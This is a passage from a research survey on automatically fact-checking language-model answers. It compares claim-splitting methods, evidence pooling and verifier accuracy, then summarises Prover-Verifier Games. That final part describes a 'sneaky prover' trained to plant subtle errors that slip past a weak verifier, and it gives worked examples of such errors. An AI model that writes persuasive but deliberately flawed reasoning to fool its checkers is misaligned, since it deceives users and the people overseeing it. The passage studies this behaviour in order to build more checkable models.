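VeriScore's claims are clean, but they miss 44% of the checkable details. If errors are spread evenly over those details, VeriScore's coverage is about 0.56 and Claimify's is about 0.88. The hypothetical ten-piece checker needed 0.84 to break even. SAFE and DnD capture many details because they keep almost everything, but about one in nine DnD claims does not follow from the text. If such a claim is false, the splitter's mistake is counted as an error in the answer.

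Claimify's developers designed this test themselves, so it may favour their system. But when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the model's verdicts on whether the claims had captured a detail.

### Too little context and too much

Metropolitansky and Larson give another example of a claim that passes on the wrong evidence because it lacks context. The original sentence calls a man named Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker will accept the claim.

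To see how often context matters, they checked each claim twice, once as the splitter wrote it and once with all the context a model could add. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the splitter. For another 8% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original did not support the expanded version, as with the two Millers.

The problem is worse for people who share a name. Gunjal and Durrett tested a checker on 726 claims from biographies of such people, for example a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. They gave the checker the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. With bare claims, it rejected only 22.4% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, because some namesake's page often seemed to confirm them. Their method, Molecular Facts, prompts a model to judge whether a name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would settle it,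 such as a profession, then adds that detail. This raised the detection rate to 38.8%, the best of the four methods they compared, but the checker still accepted most of the unsupported claims.

If a claim includes too much context, a checker's rejection no longer shows which part is false. For example, a splitter might turn "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but does not mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett tested this using model-written evidence with such gaps. Needless context turned a correct acceptance into a rejection for 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's method and 9.6% of those rewritten with a simpler instruction. In a biography with 30 claims, that is about 0.5 to 3 claims. Real evidence may have fewer or different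 gaps.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze tried to avoid the trade-off with DnDScore, a method that shows the judge both the bare claim and a version with context, but asks only whether the bare claim is true. One bare claim was "He began his wrestling career". The longer version named the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera but wrongly gave another wrestler's name as his alias. A judge that saw only the longer version rejected it, while DnDScore accepted the bare claim. That verdict is right about the career, but the false alias goes unchecked unless it also appears in a separate claim.

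DnDScore changed 17% of the verdicts reached by judging the claims alone, almost always from "unsupported" to "supported". Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, without the context, the judge had rejected "She has appeared in several television series", a claim about Susan Sarandon. But Wanner and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the context may also have led the judge to accept more false claims.

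### The same text with different scores

DnD split the Copilot answers into nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore did. The number of claims varied just as widely on the biographies that Wanner and colleagues split using six methods.

The effect on the final score depends on what else changes. In the DnDScore experiments, the biographies scored 33.0% with one splitter and 35.9% with DnD's bare claims, a small difference. Adding context to the claims raised these scores to 46.0% and 47.7%. The highest score, 61.5%, came from adding context to the sentences before splitting them and then showing it to the judge as well. Part of that increase may be double counting, because a fact added to several sentences can turn into several claims. (Answerers can also raise their scores with trivial claims.)

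The spread from 33.0% to 61.5% is about as wide as the gap human checkers found between InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model without a search engine (42.5%), and PerplexityAI, which had one (71.5%). Two factuality scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same splitter, method of adding context and judge.

### Sharing evidence between claims

The systems described so far judge each claim on its own evidence. FactReasoner, by Marinescu and colleagues, pools the evidence for all the claims in an answer. A model compares each claim with each retrieved text and estimates how strongly the text supports or contradicts it. The system then calculates the probability that each claim is true.

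In one of their examples, one text supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. Before seeing the evidence, the system considers the claim as likely to be true as false. If both texts are reliable, then:

- weight for "true" = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08
- weight for "false" = (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.18
- probability that the claim is true = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31

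The paper calculates a probability of 0.32 because it allows a 1% chance that each text is wrong. If a third text contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59 and the claim passes.

Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already checked claim by claim. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, FActScore's method reached an F1 of 0.73 and VeriScore's reached 0.64. FactReasoner scored 0.71 when each claim had only its own evidence and 0.83 when claims shared evidence. A text retrieved for one claim often settled another, and the average number of undecided claims per biography fell from 16 to 9. Comparing the texts with one another, as in the example with three texts, did not improve the results further because most of the texts agreed.

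FActScore's method again came close to the true average, estimating that 59% of the claims had support when 62% did, but many of the claims it accepted were wrong.

Pooling requires many more comparisons. With 31 claims per biography and three texts per claim, a checker may have to compare up to 93 texts with every claim, or almost 2,900 claim-text pairs, whereas a conventional checker makes 31 judgments. The improvement is also established only for biographies. Marinescu and colleagues could not measure accuracy on history questions from an online forum because nobody had checked those claims by hand. The source made a large difference on these questions. With the same judge, FactReasoner found support for about 10 claims per answer in Wikipedia and about 17 through Google.

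FactReasoner links claims only through the evidence they share. It does not test whether one claim follows from another, or whether true claims together give a false impression.

### Checking research reports in 2026

VeriScore was slow, taking about four hours to extract claims from 400 answers on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced a faster version. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, but with GPT-5 as its model.

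Newer systems check the long research reports that AI agents write after many searches, usually with citations. A citation alone is weak evidence that a statement is true. In a 2023 study by Min and colleagues, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of its unsupported sentences. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) adds that checking citations misses every claim without one, and that a cited source may be wrong. Its checker is an agent that extracts statements from the whole report and searches for evidence itself. The agent can also see the surrounding passage and the original task when it judges a statement, so less depends on rewriting each claim well.

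*DeepFact* (2026) compared several approaches on claims from research reports. The best conventional pipeline, which judges claims from short search excerpts, was right 58.5% of the time. The best earlier research agent reached 69.1%, and DeepFact's agent reached 83.4%. The conventional pipelines tended to mark a claim as unsupported whenever their search failed, while general research agents accepted sources that were merely on the same topic. DeepFact's agent runs further searches on the technical details that decide whether a source supports the claim. Deeper search alone did not help the earlier agent, whose accuracy fell slightly to 68.3% while its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim. Checking claims in groups made DeepFact's agent much cheaper, with a small loss of accuracy.

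DeepFact still counts undecided claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports with one another, separates the two categories. Its checker judges whether the cited source supports each claim and, separately, whether all the available evidence does. Either verdict can be "partial", and the checker does not treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. Suppose a report correctly says that the regulator approved drug D in 2021 but cites the 2019 trial. A trial report from 2019 cannot support a claim about a 2021 approval, so the checker should find the claim unsupported by its cited source but supported by the evidence as a whole.

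## Does splitting make automatic fact-checkers more accurate?

Most fact-checking systems split an answer before they judge it. To test whether splitting helps, researchers have to also give the same checker the unsplit text and compare the verdicts. Splitting makes the checker several points more accurate in some of these comparisons and less accurate in others.

### Conflicting early results

In 2023 Kamoi and colleagues reported that splitting sentences improved the accuracy of entailment models, which estimate how likely it is that one text follows from another. They compared the scores for whole sentences with the combined scores for the pieces. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. On WiCE, their dataset of Wikipedia sentences, splitting raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.3% for T5-Large,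 the smaller of two models, and from 80.2% to 83.2% for the larger T5-3B. Across four datasets the smaller model gained 2.4 to 7.0 points. The larger model benefited less on every dataset, and its score fell by 0.7 points on one. Crowd workers checked the splits of 700 sentences and found a missing or incorrect piece in only 8.6% of them.

A year later, *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the same splitting instructions on nine datasets and found almost no benefit. GPT-4's average balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of a run rose from $107 to $212. MiniCheck-FT5, the paper's own small checker, fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. SummaC-CV, the weakest of the eight checkers, lost the most, falling from 62.1% to 58.8%. GPT-4's accuracy changed more on some individual datasets, rising 5.6 points on sentences written by AI search engines and falling 2.8 points on WiCE.

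The two tests differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. The MiniCheck test rejected a sentence if any piece failed, which is stricter than the harmonic mean Kamoi and colleagues used. It also scored verdicts at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The MiniCheck models were also trained on examples in which a single unsupported fact made the whole claim unsupported, so they may already have been checking each part of a sentence without a splitter.

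Both tests supplied the evidence along with the claim. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence, even if it is not necessary for judging a claim against that evidence. Getting a verdict on each sentence also does not always require a separate request for each one. GPT-4 was about as accurate when it labelled all the sentences of a summary in one request as when it judged them one by one, and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72.

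The third early result comes from FELM, a collection of ChatGPT answers that people had checked segment by segment. According to Hu and colleagues, ChatGPT became a more accurate checker on FELM when it judged separate claims, while GPT-4 became less accurate. This suggested that splitting helps weak checkers and hurts strong ones.

### Three splitters and three checkers

Hu and colleagues set out to explain the disagreement by running different splitters and checkers through the same pipeline. They used four datasets:

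- WiCE, with 382 sentences from Wikipedia
- ClaimDecomp, with 400 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact
- FELM, with 184 ChatGPT answers about history, society and general knowledge
- BingChat, with 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot, five to ten times as long as the texts in the other datasets

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split the texts following instructions from VeriScore, FActScore or Kamoi and colleagues. The checkers were AlignScore (a small model from 2023), a larger version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. The system searched for evidence separately for each piece, in Wikipedia for WiCE and through Google for the rest. GPT-4o-mini did not check WiCE because its checking instructions were written for Google results. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

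| Dataset | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore split | Kamoi split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
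| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting improved AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weaker checkers and tends to hurt stronger ones.

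AlignScore's gains matter little in practice, however. Without splitting, it performed close to chance on every dataset, so it had little room to get worse, and its best result with splitting was only 56.9%. On WiCE, switching from AlignScore to MiniCheck would help far more than adding any splitter.

The choice of splitter also mattered. FActScore's instructions produce the most pieces, about 4 per WiCE sentence and 58 per BingChat answer, and they lowered the accuracy of the two better checkers in all seven comparisons. VeriScore's instructions produce fewer pieces and raised accuracy in four of the seven. But VeriScore's gain for GPT-4o-mini on FELM, from 65.3% to 67.3%, could be chance, since the test used only 184 answers. When a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the splitting, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

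### More errors caught or just more rejections?

Balanced accuracy combines two rates that splitting can move in different directions. Hu and colleagues also published how often each checker accepted supported texts, and from this one can work out both rates:

| Checker and dataset | Split | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck on WiCE | none | 87% | 27% |
| MiniCheck on WiCE | FActScore | 89% | 47% |
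| GPT-4o-mini on FELM | none | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini on FELM | VeriScore | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini on FELM | FActScore | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini on BingChat | none | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini on BingChat | FActScore | 82% | 83% |
| MiniCheck on BingChat | none | 81% | 77% |
| MiniCheck on BingChat | FActScore | 14% | 13% |

On FELM, both splitters raised GPT-4o-mini's error detection rate by about 15 points, but FActScore's extra pieces brought many more false alarms. On WiCE, MiniCheck already caught most unsupported sentences without splitting, so splitting helped it catch almost no others and added false alarms.

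In the BingChat results, splitting changed how strict each checker was but left it no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted most of the whole answers, right or wrong, and rejected most of them after splitting. MiniCheck did the reverse, probably because short claims are more likely than long answers to match a single piece of evidence closely. GPT-4o-mini may give very low scores to claims that its search does not settle, and a few such scores pull down the harmonic mean.

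Some of the measured effect of splitting may therefore come from using the same threshold of 0.5 for whole texts and for combined scores. A separate threshold for each would make the comparison fairer. Kamoi and colleagues' AUROC results do not depend on a choice of threshold, so they are better evidence that splitting can help a small model tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

### Easier pieces, more noise

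Hu and colleagues explain their results with a simple formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Then:

accuracy on the whole = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Here k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d is the average complexity of the pieces. The error rate e_r is the chance that a search for the whole text brings up misleading evidence. E_r is this error accumulated over the searches for all the pieces, and E_d is the error that the splitter adds. Splitting helps if the checker's gain in accuracy on simpler pieces outweighs the additional errors from searching and splitting.

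An invented example shows why the same split can help one checker and hurt another. Suppose that e_r is 5%, E_d is 5% and E_r is 15%. Before counting these errors, a weak checker is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on pieces, and a strong checker is right 85% of the time on whole texts and 90% on pieces. After counting them, splitting raises the weak checker's accuracy from 57% to 65% but lowers the strong checker's from 81% to 73%, because the strong checker gains much less from working on pieces and the added errors are the same.

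Hu and colleagues did not measure E_d or E_r, so the formula offers an explanation but cannot predict whether a particular system will benefit from splitting. Unlike the ten-piece model described earlier, it also uses one accuracy figure for both kinds of mistake, so it cannot show a checker becoming stricter or more lenient.

### How many pieces for how long a text?

The formula implies that splitting should help more with complex texts. Hu and colleagues tested this with MiniCheck as the checker. They lengthened each WiCE claim by adding the sentences that came before it in the Wikipedia article. Splitting had lowered accuracy on the original claims, but it raised accuracy slightly on the longer ones, from 55.5% to between 55.6% and 56.5%. They also cut the FELM answers into short claims. Two of the three splitters had raised accuracy on the full answers, but splitting the short claims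 lowered it from 62.9% to between 59.8% and 61.9%.

Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the evidence from WiCE is weak. The gains are one point or less, and Hu and colleagues kept each claim's original label after adding the earlier sentences, so some texts labelled "supported" may contain sentences that nobody checked.

Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence that splitting can improve accuracy by varying the number of pieces. They combined single-sentence claims from BingChat into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o divide each text into a set number of pieces. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For nine-sentence texts, it was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six pieces and 0.62 again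 with nine.

Hu and colleagues suggest splitting longer texts into fewer pieces than they have sentences, which is much coarser than the usual splits from FActScore or VeriScore. By this rule, the original two-sentence answer about drug D should stay whole or be split into at most two pieces, though we would then know less about where an error is.

### Errors that the splitter adds

To see what goes wrong, Hu and colleagues read cases in which a checker had judged the whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after splitting. They found four types of splitting error:

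- Omission of context. A text attributes France's cancellation of 183 Pakistani visas and its deportation of 118 people to Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The pieces mention the cancellations and deportations but not the criticism.
- Ambiguity. A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium becomes "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could refer to any bacterium.
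- Over-decomposition. From an answer about a Russian fighter jet, the splitter extracts "I am an AI language model" and lists each of the jet's problems separately.
- Alteration of meaning. A text claims that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter writes that they did not.

In the last example, the splitter corrected the error, so every piece is true and even a perfect checker would approve the plainly false original text.

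Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for these errors in the splits. Its findings matched those of human reviewers on 83% of 100 examples. FActScore's splits contained far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's tended to omit context, as the two methods' aims would suggest.

Having a model revise the splits recovered much of the lost accuracy. The model received definitions of the four errors, looked for them in each split and wrote a better version. It could also decide that a text needed no splitting. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, revising FActScore's splits raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% on FELM, from 49.9% to 56.7% on BingChat, and from 58.1% to 58.6% on ClaimDecomp. Revising VeriScore's splits raised it by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

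After review, both splitters did better than no splitting on all three datasets, by between 0.1 and 3.0 points. These margins are small, but they suggest that splitting need not harm the stronger checkers. Much of the harm to GPT-4o-mini came from bad splits, and some of the recovery may have come from splitting less.

### Matching evidence to each piece

Even a good split may not help if the checker has to find the relevant evidence for each piece among many articles. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (February 2026) tested this on 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news, which a model had split into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. All the articles were published within two days of the event.

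Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from 2025, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. Without splitting, its balanced accuracy was 60.7%. In the other conditions, it saw the sub-claims with either the same full set of articles repeated after each one or only the matching sentences. Most conditions also gave it a verdict on each sub-claim, which came from the annotators, from Qwen3-14B itself or from a graph neural network (a model that treats tweets and articles as linked points). Balanced accuracy was as follows:

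| Verdicts supplied on the sub-claims | Full evidence repeated | Matching evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' verdicts | 61.2% | 65.6% |
| None | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-14B's verdicts | 44.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph network's verdicts | 44.0% | 59.6% |

When annotators supplied the verdicts and each claim had its own matching evidence, splitting gave a statistically significant gain of 4.9 points. When annotators supplied the verdicts but the same evidence was repeated for every claim, the gain was 0.5 points and could have been due to chance. When a model supplied the verdicts and the evidence was repeated, the results were worse than a coin toss.

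The 65.6% is closer to an upper limit than a realistic forecast, since an ordinary user has neither correct verdicts nor hand-picked evidence. Even when given the correct verdict on every piece, the model misjudged surprisingly many of the rumours. With matching evidence but no verdicts, its F1 was 54.9%, below the 56.4% for unsplit rumours, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher.

The test on two other datasets used sub-claims with repeated evidence and no verdicts, which is closer to ordinary use. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.2% on 1,181 claims with several sources each. It barely changed on 163 claims about COVID-19, going from 75.6% to 75.3%.

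*The Alignment Bottleneck* also concludes that a checker passes on less error when it abstains than when it guesses wrongly. The graph network answered "unverified" for 35% of the sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. Its verdicts were much worse overall, with an F1 of 46% against 57%. But with matching evidence, replacing the annotators' verdicts with the graph network's lowered the final F1 by 4.3 points, not much more than the 3.0 points lost with Qwen3-14B's.

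This supports abstaining only indirectly. Qwen3-14B's less cautious verdicts still led to the better final result, and the graph network recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, against 31% for Qwen3-14B. The graph network's results also varied widely between runs. A more direct test would be to replace some of a single checker's wrong guesses with "unverified" and check whether the final verdicts improve.

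### Does the rule about weak checkers still hold?

The checkers in Hu and colleagues' experiment are now old, and reasoning models can work through the parts of a claim on their own before answering. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) tested whether such models still benefit from splitting. A model turned each claim into questions, such as whether a certain wrestler won a certain title. The checker received the claim, the evidence and the questions, and gave a single verdict on the whole claim.

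On WiCE, the benefit depended on the checker's instructions. With two sets of instructions that Roy Dipta and Ferraro wrote, the questions raised the balanced accuracy of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, from 79.1% to 83.5% and from 79.4% to 83.3%. With instructions adapted from MiniCheck, its balanced accuracy was 84.0% without the questions and 84.1% with them. The MiniCheck instructions state that the evidence must support all the information in the claim, and that requirement improved accuracy about as much as splitting did.

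The questions seem to have made o4-mini check parts of the claims that it would otherwise have overlooked. With one of the weaker sets of instructions, it caught 64% of the unsupported claims without questions and 75% with them, while its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 8%. With the MiniCheck instructions, it already caught 85% without questions.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro also removed hidden assumptions from the questions. For example, "Which Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes that there was an Oscar that year, so they asked about that first. On 300 biomedical claims, this raised o4-mini's accuracy with the MiniCheck instructions from 71.8% to 74.7%, 0.4 points above the 74.3% it scored with no questions. On WiCE, removing the assumptions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

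The checker used these questions as a checklist and never judged the pieces separately. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro had a model answer the questions and then passed its answers to the checker, accuracy on the biomedical claims fell in five of six comparisons, by up to three points. They suspect that wrong answers led the checker to wrong final verdicts, much as wrong verdicts on sub-claims did with the Twitter rumours.

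Whether a checker would otherwise overlook part of the text predicts the benefit of splitting better than the checker's strength does. Oversights are more likely with a weak model, a long answer or loose instructions. In the MiniCheck test, the weakest checker lost the most from splitting, while o4-mini, a far stronger model than AlignScore, gained four points when its instructions were poor. The quality of the split also matters. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a splitter trained for the task beat VeriScore's by two points of F1 with about the same number of claims.

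None of these tests used a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would probably gain less from splitting single sentences, since even o4-mini gained almost nothing once it had good instructions. Splitting may help more with long reports, because there is more to overlook.

In *SoK*, a September survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on splitting "explicitly mixed". They found no criterion in the 121 works they surveyed for deciding whether a split preserves the truth of the original claim. They suggest stating one in natural logic, which draws inferences directly from the wording of sentences, and testing existing splitters against it. Such a test should reject the split about the French visas, because both pieces could be true even if the criticism had nothing to do with the decisions. However, they warn that a split can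 preserve the truth of a claim and still lose what a reader would infer from that claim.

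## What did training models to be checkable by hurried people show?

The fact-checking systems described so far check answers as written. Another approach is to train the answerer to write so that a weak checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution.

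The researchers first rewarded a baseline model only for reaching the right final answer. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that hurried people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained models.

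### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call the answerer the prover and the weak checker the verifier. The verifier is a small model that reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A prover is checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family, including one that is trying to deceive it.

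The two conditions are useful only together, as are the detection and false alarm rates. "Correct" refers to the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

No person or neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a helpful prover that was usually right, a verifier that accepted most of the helpful prover's correct solutions, and deceptive provers that struggled to get wrong solutions accepted. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, the two conditions hold exactly when a certain game between prover and verifier is in equilibrium. Real language models do not satisfy those assumptions, so the proof motivates the training method but does not guarantee that it works.

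### The training loop

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A single model played two provers, one helpful and one sneaky, depending on its instructions. The sneaky instructions asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and warned the model not to point it out. Each round of training had two phases:

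1. The verifier compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learned to give the correct ones higher scores. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote solutions to a separate set of problems. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

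Both models then went back to their starting state for the next round, but the verifier's training data now included the solutions that had fooled the previous verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks. According to OpenAI's summary, training ended once the prover could no longer find any.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A below-average solution earns −1 in either role. An above-average solution earns its distance from the average if its correctness suits the role, and loses that amount if it does not. Here is an invented batch of four:

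| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

As the third solution shows, the helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution if the verifier rates it unconvincing, which pushes the prover towards legibility.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding mistakes. Late in that training, a very small model could still identify which prover had written a solution, whereas with the better reward it did little better than chance in the last round.

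The size of the verifier mattered too. With a verifier that had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced poor, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. They suggest, however, that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

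### The test with people

For the main test, 75 contractors judged solutions to problems the models had not trained on. The solutions came from the starting model, two stages of correctness-only training, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each person saw about as many correct as incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would be right about half the time. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

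The contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. They got no feedback on their verdicts and worked for at most four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness.

Hurried people could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They became slower and less accurate when checking the correctness-only model, especially on problems it could not reliably solve, which are the ones where a user most needs to catch mistakes. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although it solved many more problems than the starting model.

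Checkability training returned the legibility of the model's solutions to its starting level but did not raise it further. The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, so its solutions were probably already easy to read.

Several features of the test limit what one can conclude from it:

- The checkers were short of time, not knowledge. Most adults can solve problems like these if they have long enough, so the results may not apply to someone checking a proof or a diagnosis that they could never have produced.
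- Length may explain part of the effect. The correctness-only solutions were longer, and the instructions acknowledged that people might not have time to read everything. A short solution has an advantage under a 45-second limit even if its reasoning is no clearer.
- People judged the reasoning, while the labels depended on the final answer. Someone who rejected a solution because of a bad step would presumably be marked wrong if the final answer happened to be right.
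- The problems may have differed between models. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which all of a model's 128 attempts were correct or all were incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. For a more accurate model, the remaining problems would tend to be harder.

Because the samples were balanced, the contractors' accuracy equals their balanced accuracy. It does not show whether they caught more wrong solutions or raised fewer false alarms.

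### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was easier to check than the correctness-only model but solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Together with OpenAI's figure, these imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

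The size of the legibility tax depends on how the models were trained. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The helpful prover also shared its weights with the sneaky one, which may be why its accuracy fell towards the end of each round. And the model used the same text to work out the solution and to explain it, so making the text readable may have interfered with solving the problem.

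### Steps appeared, but nobody tested them

The solutions became more orderly even though Kirchner and colleagues did not impose a format and neither reward depended on having separate steps. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The starting model gave two brief calculations, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover first stated Aliya's age, then repeated the relevant relationship before each calculation. A reader could check each step without searching the question for the facts it used.

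These steps may not be entirely due to the game. The instructions asked the prover to explain every step, and the starting model had already learned from worked solutions.

We also don't know whether the steps helped. As training went on, the provers' solutions changed in wording, detail and length as well as layout. Kirchner and colleagues did not test the effect of layout alone by showing people the same content with and without steps, the kind of comparison that the next section describes. Each contractor also gave one verdict on a whole solution instead of judging steps separately. The experiment is therefore evidence for training against a small checker, and only indirectly for splitting.

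### One bad step among good ones

The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones were more subtle. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how valid each small portion of a solution was. Over the rounds, the average rating of the incorrect solutions rose, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The later solutions were sound in most portions and clearly wrong in at least one.

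In an example from the third round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each person owes $100. Its only error was the division. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

A single mistake like this is easy to miss for someone who cannot read everything. For example, a checker who has time for only half of the steps, picked at random, would have a 50% chance of reaching a single mistake, but about a 94% chance of reaching at least one of four mistakes in different steps.

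Someone who can check every step needs only a calculator to find the wrong division. But averaging the step ratings would tend to hide the error, and the sneaky prover's average rating improved with training.

Other errors are harder to catch by checking each step on its own. In a third-round solution to the problem about Shawna, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. The arithmetic, 3 × 5 = 15, is correct, so a checker can catch the error only by comparing the calculation with the relationship stated in the question.

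GPT-4 was also a far stronger checker than the small verifier, so its low ratings do not prove that a weak checker would notice the same flaws. Training had favoured the mistakes that a weak checker overlooked. A checker may therefore catch fewer mistakes in solutions written to deceive than its detection rate on ordinary mistakes suggests.

There is only weak evidence that people also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the training rounds. They judged the solutions in training order over a month, so the subtlest ones came last. Practice would normally make people more accurate, but tiredness or boredom could have produced the same decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed", but they report the decline in the abstract without this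 warning.

### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested reducing the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn its working into a clear explanation. They also worried that putting pressure on a model's working could teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026 and called the training method a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver only to reach correct answers, then left it unchanged. A faithful translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions convincingly while keeping their answers. A sneaky translator, which was also given the true answer, learned to write convincing arguments for a different one. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

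They also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier has to accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover doesn't have to solve every problem correctly. A model that is often wrong can therefore still be checkable, which seems closer to what a user needs from a checker.

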